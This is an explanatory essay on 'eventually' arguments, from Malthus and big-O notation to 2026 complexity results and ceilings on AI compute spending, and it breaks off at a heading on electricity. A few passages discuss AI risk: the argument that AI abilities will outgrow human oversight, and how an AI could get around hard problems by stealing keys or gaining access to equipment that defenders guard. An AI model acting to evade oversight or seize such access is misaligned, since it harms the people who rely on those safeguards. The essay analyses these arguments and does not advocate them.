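# "Eventually" arguments about AI risk: growth rates, constants, ceilings and timescales

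## What an "eventually" argument claims and what it leaves out

An "eventually" argument is an argument that one quantity will overtake another, or pass some threshold, because of how fast it grows. Many arguments about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) take this form. For example, the two quantities might be the abilities of AI systems and people's ability to check those systems' work. An "eventually" argument leaves open the crossing time, which is when the faster-growing quantity draws level with the other.

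Such arguments are much older than AI, and the best known of them is about food.

### Malthus's two ratios

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Thomas Robert Malthus argued that unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while the food supply grows by at most the same fixed amount in each such period. If both start at 1, both reach 2 after 25 years, but population exceeds food by 4 to 3 after 50 years and by 256 to 9 after 200. More food would delay the shortage but not prevent it, because repeated doubling eventually overtakes repeated addition of any fixed amount.

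Malthus thought that "checks" would hold population down to what the food supply allowed, so he did not expect there ever to be 256 mouths to 9 rations. *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health* recounts that disease, famine and war were the "positive" checks, and restrictions on marriage the "preventive" one. The food supply therefore acts as a ceiling, a level that a growing quantity cannot pass. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich used the same comparison to predict spreading famine, epidemic and war. *What is driving the global decline of human fertility* points out that this prediction has not come true, though hunger still kills many children in places such as sub-Saharan Africa.

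Both of Malthus's ratios turned out wrong, but over two centuries his arithmetic rule for food missed by a small factor and his geometric rule for population by a factor of about 60. World population was about 1 billion in 1800. Nine doublings would have brought it to 512 billion by 2025, but the United Nations (2024) put it at 8.2 billion in 2024, which is about three doublings. The rule for food, read literally, gives ten times the output of 1800 by 2025. Actual output must have grown at least eightfold if people eat no worse than they did then, and it probably grew more. The economist David Lam, in the University of Michigan's *World Population Day*, credited the green revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops, with a 41 per cent rise in food production per head between 1960 and 2009.

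The main assumption that failed was that people would keep having as many children as the food supply allowed. Births fell while food was becoming more plentiful. Demographers call the shift from many births and early deaths to few births and long lives the demographic transition, and Bongaarts (2009), in *Human population growth and the demographic transition*, stressed that countries are at very different stages of it. The world's average birth rate fell from about 5 children per woman in 1950 to a little above 2 today, according to Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*. The United Nations expects population to peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

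The food ratio also failed over the last half-century, in both form and size. *Agricultural productivity* reports that farm output tripled in the fifty years after 1961 while population doubled, on only 12 per cent more cropland. That works out at geometric growth of roughly 2.2 per cent a year for food, faster than the roughly 1.4 per cent for population.

The opposite "eventually" argument is that falling birth rates must lead to human extinction. It assumes that births will stay below replacement permanently, which is as strong an assumption as Malthus's. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) give this some support in *The Economics of a Shrinking World*. They think humanity is probably below replacement as of 2026, and of the 236 country trends in their model, 219 point downwards and none is levelling off. But they find that none of the usual explanations fits the pattern, and without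 a known cause, the trend is a weak basis for a claim about all future generations.

### Five kinds of growth

Malthus's ratios are examples of linear and exponential growth. Arguments about AI also use polynomial, logistic and hyperbolic growth. In the table, every quantity starts at 1, and *t* counts periods of time.

| Growth | Formula | t = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
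| Linear | 1 + t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Polynomial | (1 + t)² | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 49 |
| Exponential | 2ᵗ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Logistic | 20 / (1 + 19 × 2⁻ᵗ) | 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 15.4 |
| Hyperbolic | 6 / (6 − t) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | no value |

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Polynomial growth of this kind adds more each time (3, then 5, then 7), but its percentage rate falls, here from 300 per cent in the first period to 36 per cent in the sixth. Exponential growth keeps its percentage rate constant, but it need not be fast. Savings at 1 per cent interest grow exponentially.

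A logistic quantity grows almost exponentially at first and slows as it nears a ceiling, which is 20 in the table. If *x* is its size, *K* the ceiling and *r* the initial rate, it grows at the rate *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*), and the last factor shrinks towards zero as *x* approaches *K*. In hyperbolic growth, by contrast, the percentage rate rises in proportion to the quantity's size, and the successive gains in the table are 20, 25, 33, 50 and 100 per cent. The formula divides by zero at *t* = 6, so this is singular growth, meaning that it would reach infinity at a finite date if its equation held throughout.

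The hyperbolic quantity eventually becomes the largest of the five, but at *t* = 4 it is the smallest and the polynomial one is the largest. Two periods later the hyperbolic quantity has passed all the others, and the exponential has passed the polynomial. The logistic quantity, third at *t* = 4, ends up smallest, because the linear one overtakes it at about *t* = 19.

### Asymptotic dominance and big-O notation

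Mathematicians express the eventual ranking as asymptotic dominance. A quantity *f* asymptotically dominates a quantity *g* if the ratio *f*/*g* grows without limit as time or size increases. If *f* = *t*² and *g* = 1,000*t*, the ratio is *t*/1,000, so *f* dominates, although it is smaller than *g* until *t* = 1,000. If *g* is 1,000,000*t* instead, *f* still dominates but does not overtake *g* until *t* = 1,000,000. The thousand and the million are constant factors, which are fixed multipliers or starting gaps that do not affect the asymptotic comparison.

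Big-O notation, which the German mathematicians Paul Bachmann and Edmund Landau introduced in number theory, rests on the same idea. A function *f*(*n*) is O(*g*(*n*)) if there are two fixed numbers, *C* and *n*₀, such that *f*(*n*) ≤ *C* × *g*(*n*) for every *n* from *n*₀ upwards. For example, 1,000*n* + 5,000 is O(*n*), since the inequality holds with *C* = 1,001 and *n*₀ = 5,000. *C* allows for any constant multiplier, and *n*₀ excludes whatever happens at small sizes. The definition requires only that the two numbers exist, so either could be as large as a trillion.

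Computer scientists discard this information on purpose. They use big-O to classify algorithms by how running time grows with the size of the input, because the time in seconds also depends on the processor, the programming language and the programmer's care. A machine twice as fast halves every running time but doesn't change how the algorithms rank. Ignoring constants lets theorists prove results that remain useful as machines change. For example, any method that sorts a list of *n* items by comparing pairs needs, in the worst case, at least some constant times *n* log *n* comparisons, and mergesort needs at most another constant times *n* log *n*. No comparison method can therefore beat mergesort's worst case by more than a constant factor. But *when* one thing will overtake another depends largely on the discarded constants.

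The comparison is also sensitive to constants in a quantity's growth rate, though not to constants that multiply the quantity. Something that grows by 3 per cent a year eventually dominates something that grows by 2.9 per cent, even if the second starts a million times larger. The ratio of the first to the second doubles about once every 700 years.

### The five premises

Suppose *f* is the faster quantity and *g* the slower one, or else a fixed threshold. To support a conclusion about real events, an "eventually" argument needs five premises:

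1. The growth rates are ordered as claimed: *f* grows faster than *g*.
2. The ordering persists until the crossing.
3. No ceiling stops *f* before it reaches *g*.
4. The crossing falls within the period that matters.
5. What happens before the crossing does not settle the outcome.

The first premise requires measuring both quantities in defined units and against the same clock, with growth rates far enough apart that measurement error could not reverse their order. Malthus's argument fails this test for the half-century after 1961. The test is harder where a quantity has no natural unit, as with "ability" or "safety", because the choice of scale can change the kind of growth. An exponential quantity, for example, grows linearly when measured by its logarithm. Changing the scale does not move the crossing if *f* and *g* share it, but if each has its own scale, the crossing is undefined until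 someone specifies what amount of one matches what amount of the other. With a fixed threshold, the first premise is trivially met because a threshold does not grow, so the argument depends entirely on the other four premises.

The second premise holds only as long as the causes of growth persist. Testing it means identifying the cause of each growth rate and asking how that cause will change before *f* overtakes *g*, including whether the changing gap between them will itself provoke a response. Malthus's population law failed on this premise. Even if *f* always grows faster than *g*, it may never catch up. Suppose *f* gains 10 per cent on *g* in the first year, 5 per cent in the second, 2.5 per cent in the third, and so on, with the gain halving each year. Its total gain approaches about 21 per cent, so if *g* began 25 per cent ahead, it stays ahead. The lead in growth rates therefore has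 to stay large enough for *f* to close the gap, and finding that *f* is still growing faster doesn't show that it will.

A ceiling is one reason why growth might not persist, but it should be a separate premise because its height matters. The logistic quantity in the table will never pass 20, but it passes 15 by the sixth period, so its ceiling only delays the crossing if the threshold is 15. Saying that nothing grows forever is therefore no objection to an "eventually" argument until someone specifies both the height of the ceiling and the threshold.

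If the first three premises hold and the lead in growth rates does not fade, it follows mathematically that *f* will overtake *g*. Whether this is useful depends on the fourth premise, and therefore on the constants, because the starting gap and the difference between the growth rates determine the crossing time. Testing that premise means first choosing the period based on the decision the argument is meant to inform, then calculating the crossing time with low and high estimates of each number. If some results fall inside the period and others outside, the premise remains unsettled.

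The economist John Maynard Keynes complained about this premise in *A Tract on Monetary Reform* (1923). The book drew on the Cambridge version of the quantity theory of money, as Hawkins noted in *Keynes's A Tract on Monetary Reform* (2023). In that theory, doubling the amount of cash doubles the price level, provided that the public and the banks keep to their habits about how much purchasing power to hold in reserve. Keynes thought this was probably true in the long run, but he objected that the long run is a poor guide to current affairs. "*In the long run* we are all dead," he wrote, and he compared economists who stop at the long run to people who can only say, in a storm, that the sea will be flat once the storm has passed.

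Keynes was asking for a forecast with a date, though readers often take his remark as indifference to the future. Between October 1920 and October 1922, the cash in circulation in Britain, in his broad sense of the term, fell by 14 per cent, from £585 million to £504 million, while prices fell by a third. The public meanwhile increased its holdings of cash and bank deposits by more than a quarter in real terms. An economist who assumed that prices move in strict proportion to cash would have predicted less than half of the fall in prices, over two years in which people with debts had to pay them. Keynes wanted the central bank to act within that time by varying interest rates to steady domestic prices.

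The fifth premise concerns the interval before the crossing, when *g* is still ahead. One can test it by listing the irreversible things that could happen in that interval. *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health* describes how United States president Lyndon Johnson shipped wheat to India in 1966 to avert a famine. World food production grew faster than population during that decade and afterwards, but this did not help people who were hungry in India that year. Events in the interval can also change the eventual outcome. Keynes allowed that a large swing in prices might permanently alter people's habits with money, in which case prices would not settle where the simple theory puts them, even after the swing had ended.

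### One form, opposite conclusions

Nothing in the five premises favours alarm over reassurance, and writers on AI have used the form for both. The first two of these examples are alarming and the last two reassuring:

- Self-improvement: AI systems that help with AI research will speed up the work that produces their successors, so AI research will eventually leave human research behind.
- Oversight: the abilities of AI systems grow faster than people's ability to check what the systems do, so eventually no human overseer will be able to tell good work from bad.
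- Attack and defence: a program contains only so many flaws and a repaired flaw stays repaired, so as both sides spend more, the defenders will eventually win.
- Compute: spending on the computing power that trains AI systems grows faster than the economy that pays for it, so the growth must eventually stall.

A person who accepts the oversight argument only because of its growth rates has no grounds to dismiss the defence argument, and vice versa. Each argument needs all five premises, and the evidence for them differs between arguments.

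## How long the overtaking takes: constants, exponents and lessons from computing

Whether a crossing falls within the period that matters is largely a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that one quantity starts at x₀ and grows exponentially at the rate a, so that its size at time t is x₀eᵃᵗ. A second quantity starts lower, at y₀, but grows at a higher rate b. The two are equal when x₀eᵃᵗ = y₀eᵇᵗ. Dividing both sides by y₀eᵃᵗ leaves x₀/y₀ = e⁽ᵇ⁻ᵃ⁾ᵗ, and taking natural logarithms gives the crossing time:

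t* = ln(x₀/y₀) / (b − a)

The starting gap counts only through its logarithm, while the difference between the growth rates divides the whole expression.

The arithmetic is easier in doublings. A thousandfold gap is about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A follower that doubles every 6 months makes two doublings a year. If the leader doubles every 12 months, it makes one doubling a year, so the gap shrinks by one doubling a year and closes in about 10 years. If the leader doubles every 7 months, it makes 1.71 doublings a year, so the gap shrinks by only 0.29 of a doubling a year and closes in about 35 years. The table gives the crossing time in years for a follower that doubles every 6 months.

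| Starting gap | Leader doubles every 12 months | Every 9 months | Every 7 months | Every 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 5.0 | 11.6 | 21.6 |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 14.9 | 34.9 | 64.8 |
| 1,000,000 times | 19.9 | 29.9 | 69.8 | 129.6 |

When the growth rates differ widely, a large constant adds little time before the crossing. For a follower that doubles every 6 months, widening the starting gap from ten times to a million times delays the crossing by less than 17 years if the leader doubles every 12 months. If the leader doubles every 6.5 months, the delay is 108 years, so the starting gap determines whether anyone now alive will see the crossing.

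Measurement errors also matter more when the growth rates are close. Suppose the gap is still a thousandfold and the leader's doubling time is uncertain by half a month either way. If the central estimate is 12 months, the crossing comes after 9.6 to 10.4 years. If it is 7 months, the crossing comes after 25 to 65 years.

### When a better exponent never pays

Computer scientists meet the same problem when they compare algorithms. Running time is often a power of the input size n, multiplied by a constant that big-O notation leaves out. A power of n is an exponential in the logarithm of n, so the crossing-time formula still applies, but it gives the *logarithm* of the input size at which the better-scaling algorithm becomes faster. That input size is the ratio of the two constants raised to the power 1/(difference in exponents).

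In matrix multiplication, a method with a lower exponent becomes faster at sizes that people use. The textbook method takes about n³ steps for two matrices with n rows and n columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix lowers the exponent to about 2.81. Because the exponents differ by about 0.19, Strassen's method becomes faster at about 37 rows if its constant is twice that of the textbook method, and at about 1,300 rows if its constant is four times as large. Programmers handle matrices of that size every day, and some use Strassen's method.

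Later methods brought the exponent below 2.38, but with constants so large that nobody runs them. Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan called such methods galactic algorithms, because they would be faster only on inputs too large to exist on Earth. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered the exponent again, to 2.25 plus an arbitrarily small amount, as Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The exponent is now almost 0.75 below the textbook one, a wide enough gap that a moderate constant doesn't matter. If the constant were a thousand times the textbook one, the new method would overtake at about 10,000 rows. With a constant a trillion times as large, that would happen only at 10¹⁶ rows, and no computer could store such a matrix.

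### 3SUM and shortest paths

Two other results from October 2026 have much smaller differences in exponent. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and the textbook algorithm takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook algorithm takes about n³ steps. In decades of work, researchers had sped both up only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Theorists came to assume that nobody could lower either exponent, and used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard too.

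The evidence for these assumptions was mostly that people had tried and failed to refute them. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from two years earlier in which the writer gave this reason and a personal opinion, and regretted having nothing stronger.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, discovered the central algorithm and checked the main results in the proof-checking language Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified, strengthened and extended the algorithm.

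Both problems reduce to finding certain "wanted" entries in the product of two matrices, one with very many rows and few columns, the other with few rows and very many columns. Computing each wanted entry separately repeats a lot of work, while computing the whole product wastes work on unwanted entries. The new algorithm starts from a recursive method for the whole product and follows only the branches that some wanted entry needs. Many wanted entries share branches, so the algorithm does less total work than either alternative. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, show this sharing more plainly. At each step of their method, an entry is the sum of six products from a common pool minus one product of its own. Their version is simpler but has weaker exponents.

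If the old and new algorithms had equal constants, the new one would be faster on 3SUM by a factor of n^0.0008. For a list of a trillion numbers, that saves about 2 per cent of the time. Halving the time requires n^0.0008 = 2, which means a list of 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers. For APSP the factor is n^0.0005, and halving the time requires a network of 2²⁰⁰⁰ points. Both sizes far exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10⁸⁰, or 2²⁶⁶.

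But the constants are not equal, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams call theirs "enormous". If the new 3SUM algorithm's constant were a thousand times larger than the textbook one, the new algorithm would break even only at about 2¹²⁴⁵⁷ numbers. For APSP, an earlier algorithm by Ryan Williams is already faster than the textbook method, by a factor that grows roughly like 2 to the power √(log n). If the factor were exactly that, with logarithms to base 2, the new algorithm would not overtake the earlier one until the network had 2 to the power of four million points.

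Alman and Vassilevska Williams expect better exponents to follow, and they left out slightly better ones of their own because the algorithms were more complicated. The result's importance is theoretical. Reductions that were once used to argue that other problems were hard now give faster algorithms for some of them, such as comparing tree-shaped data like the folded structures of RNA. Other problems, such as finding three points in a plane that lie on one line, are known only to be at least as hard as 3SUM. The result doesn't give a faster algorithm for these, but it removes the main evidence that none exists.

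### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The other major result of that month concerns 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has n variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find values that satisfy every clause. The problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question.

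Trying every combination of values for the n variables in a 3-SAT problem takes 2ⁿ steps. The best earlier algorithms need about 1.307ⁿ in the worst case, which is still exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which, for some fixed δ above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps.

OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and Anthropic also published a refutation. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2^O(n log log n / √log n) times a fixed power of the formula's size. The fraction log log n / √log n tends to zero, so the exponent eventually falls below δn for every δ. This also refutes a stronger version of the hypothesis, about formulas with longer clauses.

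*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one form of the method, which counts the solutions of a formula. Counting would be easy if the variables fell into groups with no clause in common, because one could count the solutions for each group and multiply. Hard formulas do not split like this, so the algorithm builds a family of related problems, one for each value of a number T. The problem at T = 0 is the original one, and at certain other values the problem splits almost completely. The count is a polynomial in T, so enough of its values and slopes at the points where the problem splits determine its value at T = 0.

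Their smallest example has three variables and two clauses, "A or B" and "B or C". The curve is the straight line 5 − 2T. At T = 1, where the problem splits, the height is 3 and the slope is −2, so the height at T = 0 must be 5, which is the correct number of solutions.

On large formulas, finding the slopes and tracking the remaining links between groups uses up nearly all the saving. With natural logarithms, the fraction log log n / √log n is 0.71 for a million variables and still 0.50 for 10³². Whether the algorithm beats an exhaustive search at a given size therefore depends on the constant hidden in the exponent, and OpenAI did not state that constant. Dias and Lima calculated how many variables a formula must have before the proved bound falls below 2ⁿ.

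| Hidden constant | Any formula | Formula with a bounded number of clauses per variable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10³² | about 55 |
| 3 | 10¹²⁶ | about 8,100 |
| 5 | 10⁵⁵⁶ | about 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 10³⁵¹⁷ | about 3 × 10⁴³ |

They then traced the actual constant through OpenAI's proof. For hard random 3-SAT formulas it is about 600,000, and the crossing comes when the number of variables is so large that writing it down would take about 530 billion binary digits.

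A proved bound can be looser than an algorithm's true running time, so these figures alone do not show that the algorithm is slow on real inputs. Szeider examined the algorithm's settings in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. The better of the algorithm's two versions tries every combination whenever the formula has fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers every formula that could fit in a computer's memory.

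Anthropic's algorithm overtakes earlier, but still only on inputs too large for practical use. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) compares it with the best known algorithms, which are harder to beat than exhaustive search. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, careful accounting and several improvements lowered the crossover point from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰. For 3-SAT in general, Majdoddin's estimate is still 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

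Majdoddin also found that better constants cannot close most of the gap. In this family of algorithms, the saving grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, so even a modest saving requires an extremely large formula. Majdoddin calculated that no algorithm built on the same kind of grid could achieve a saving on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. A usable method would need a saving that grows much faster, which would require a different kind of construction.

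### What the refutation changes

The ETH-refuting algorithm changes nothing for people who solve 3-SAT problems in practice. Their programs mostly use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, and continues until it reaches a contradiction. It then adds a clause that rules out the combination of values that caused the contradiction, goes back and tries again. This takes exponential time in the worst case, but formulas from engineering have structure that lets the solver discard huge numbers of combinations at once. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicted that no version of the ETH-refuting algorithm will ever beat this method.

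Theorists had more to lose, because they had derived hundreds of results of the form "if ETH is true, this problem needs at least so much time". *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that most can be repaired by using the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It rules out solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, and the new algorithms do not contradict it. Under this hypothesis, many of the old lower bounds survive with only slightly smaller exponents. For example, colouring a network with three colours so that no neighbours match still needs more than 2^(n^0.99) steps.

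The episode is also a reason to be cautious about forecasts. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow accepted that assumptions such as the strong form of ETH might be false, but thought nobody was likely to disprove them soon. That forecast held for a decade, until a single AI-generated proof overturned it.

### The argument that complexity will keep AI weak

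Some writers have argued that advanced AI will change little because running times grow so steeply. This reassuring "eventually" argument holds that the difficulty of problems grows faster than any machine's power to solve them, so greater intelligence soon stops helping. Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, collects and answers several versions in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

The technology writer Ramez Naam considers a case in which designing a mind takes effort proportional to the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only √2 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI itself. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued similarly that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, so people who work on them need not fear for their jobs.

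Branwen reconstructs the general argument as a chain of premises, of which these five matter most:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to hard classes, such as the NP-complete problems.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger problems than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
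5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.

Branwen grants that the conclusion follows but rejects most of the premises. Against the first, he points out that proofs of hardness usually concern exact answers to the worst cases of a general problem, which practical tasks seldom require. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, is a standard hard problem. Yet people have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities and found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. The planning researcher Jussi Rintanen translated a satellite-scheduling problem into a formula with nearly 20 million variables, and his program solved it in under 15 seconds. Agents can also change the task, as when a warehouse robot that sees poorly follows barcodes on the floor.

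Branwen objects to the third premise because complexity classes leave out constant factors. Two agents can face the same growth in difficulty even if one has better code, specialised chips and a million times more computing power.

How much this helps depends on how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. If a task takes n² steps, a thousand times more computing power handles an input about 32 times larger. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the same increase adds only about ten to n, taking it from 100 variables to 110, say. Constant factors can therefore make a great difference on polynomial tasks. On truly exponential ones, premise 3 is close to correct, and the reply has to rely on approximation, easier cases and changes to the task.

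It also rests on the fourth and fifth premises, where Branwen's case is stronger. In a competition, a competitor with a small advantage can win the whole prize. The essay compares Magnus Carlsen, whose peak chess rating was 2,882, with a 2016 program rated 3,358. The standard rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94 per cent in a single game. If that is treated as its chance of winning each game, its chance of winning a five-game match is 99.8 per cent. Yet neither player comes close to solving chess. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson making the same point, that machines that wanted to defeat humanity would not need to solve every hard problem, only to have better imperfect methods than people do.

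### Objections to the reply

Complexity theorists know these caveats well, and they can accept nearly all of them and still object to the essay's conclusion that complexity classes offer little guidance about what AI systems can do. A problem's class is fairly good evidence of how hard it is in practice. Sorting a list is easy in theory and in practice, and simulating a large quantum system on an ordinary computer is hard in both. Exceptions such as the travelling salesman problem are well known partly because they are unusual.

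Some of the essay's ways around computational hardness also achieve less than Branwen suggests. Branwen lists randomised algorithms among them, but most theorists expect that any problem with a fast randomised algorithm also has a fast deterministic one. The essay also uses quantum computers as an example of how much constant factors matter, but their advantage is that the number of steps grows more slowly on certain tasks, while each step takes far more resources than on an ordinary chip.

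A more serious objection is that some useful tasks stay hard even on average and even for approximate answers. Long-range prediction of chaotic systems is probably one, and breaking well-designed codes is another. Branwen answers that an agent can get around such obstacles. It may control a system that it cannot predict, and an intelligence agency that cannot break a code can steal the key or tap the computer before it encrypts anything. But these routes require access to equipment, which defenders can guard. If an AI system has to get into a building to read a message, its intelligence has not removed the limit, and guarding the building still provides some protection.

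The reply also does not show that AI systems will improve themselves quickly. If designing better minds is hard enough, even a system well above human level might make slow progress at it. Rejecting Naam's conclusion does not settle how fast the difficulty grows.

### What the 2026 results do to the premises

Mathematically, the refutations barely affect the argument. 3SUM and APSP were never intractable, since their textbook algorithms take only n² and n³ steps. 3-SAT remains NP-complete, and P versus NP remains open. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. The first premise keeps its formal basis, and because the new algorithms are not faster at any usable input size, they don't let anyone solve larger problems. Branwen had listed overturning an unproved conjecture as one way around a complexity barrier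 but ranked it the least important in practice, and the events of October 2026 support that ranking.

How the results were produced weakens the argument more. Theorem proving is among the hard tasks in Branwen's first premise, and Myhrvold had expected hard mathematics to keep people in work. In a single release in October 2026, OpenAI published solutions to 372 open problems, including the new matrix multiplication exponent. Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity that its AI had solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it was given, a rate that would be expected if theorem proving remains hard in general. The 372 solutions still go far beyond the "slightly larger problems" of premise 3, and nobody had to find a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem to produce them.

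In Computational Complexity, Fortnow describes a world that has most of the benefits of P = NP without its main drawback, the loss of secure codes. He is running out of practical problems that would still need P = NP, and his only example is breaking codes.

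## Ceilings on growth: the case of computing power

Two opposite "eventually" arguments start from the growth of computing power (compute). The alarming one is that any AI capability needs only a finite amount of compute, so as compute grows, there will eventually be enough. The reassuring one is that nothing grows exponentially forever, so growth in compute must eventually slow, and AI progress with it.

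A ceiling on compute blocks a capability only if it is lower than the amount of compute the capability needs. If the ceiling is higher, the capability arrives even though growth eventually ends. The amount needed also falls over time, because better algorithms get the same result from fewer arithmetic operations. A capability that needs slightly more compute than the ceiling allows may therefore come within reach after compute has stopped growing.

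### Current growth rates

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the run that produces a model. For years the standard estimate was that it grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year in the largest language models. *Trends in AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, updated in November 2026, now puts the factor at 5 a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 6. The largest training run whose size is known, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for compute and the things that drive it, over slightly different periods.

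| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5 times | 5 months |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times | 7 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Power drawn by the largest training runs | 2.2 times | 11 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 21 months |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI chips | 1.4 times | 25 months |
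| Length of a training run | 1.4 times | 25 months |

Spending accounts for most of the growth. It rises 3.5-fold a year, while the compute each dollar buys rises 1.49-fold. Together these give 5.2-fold annual growth in compute, close to the measured 5-fold. If spending stopped rising, compute would double about every 21 months, a quarter of its present speed. The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* similarly projects that training compute will grow 3 to 4 times more slowly after 2027–2029.

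Longer training runs supplied about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018, but this source of growth is already close to its limit. A run longer than about nine months probably wastes money, and Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach that length around 2027. Developers could make up the difference by paying for more chips.

### Money

Money may be the first limit on computing power, because AI spending is growing much faster than the economy that pays for it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates capital spending on AI chips and data centres at nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. Total world output is therefore a ceiling about 100 times higher. If spending tripled every year, it would grow 100-fold in ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

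Nobody will spend the whole of world output on computers, so the real ceiling is lower, but how much lower does not much affect the date at which spending reaches it. If spending triples every year, it reaches a ceiling of 10 per cent of world output after 2.1 years instead of 4.2. Any tenfold error in the ceiling moves the date by 2.1 years, since ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1. The error matters more when growth is slower. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. At that rate, spending takes 8.7 years to grow 100-fold, and a tenfold error in the ceiling moves the date by 4.3 years.

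The height of the ceiling matters much more to what the money can buy. A ceiling one tenth as high allows one tenth of the yearly spending, and a capability that requires more spending than that can't be built until chips or algorithms improve.

The leading developers have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 per cent and grow a third faster than the world total each year, their share will reach about 80 per cent within five years, and it cannot exceed 100 per cent. After that, their compute could keep quadrupling every year only if the world's AI spending grew about 2.7-fold a year, even with chips improving at the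 current rate. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $140 trillion in 2032, which is more than the world's current annual output. Epoch AI concludes that growth on this scale is possible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy, which would raise the ceiling.

For now, borrowing has kept investment funded. Five large technology companies were on course for their capital spending to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind chips and data centres for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the plan. Larger companies guaranteed much of this debt. Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, agreed to cover part of any losses on $30 billion of it. Lenders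 charged 5.75 per cent on most of the guaranteed debt and 8.5 per cent on a further $4.5 billion that had no guarantee and a weaker claim to repayment. Epoch AI infers that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That is convincing for tens of billions of dollars, but a few guarantors could not back several trillion a year.

Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning and use. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about half a year, but a data centre takes one to two years and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Investors who want to see returns from one stage before paying for the next must wait longer each time. On this estimate, OpenAI's first trillion-dollar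 cluster would come around 2035, rather than in 2030 as the trend alone would imply. The slowdown has not yet appeared in the companies' accounts. The estimate assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2 times a year, and in November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put growth in compute spending at 3 times a year for OpenAI and 4 times for Anthropic.

### Electricity and local opposition

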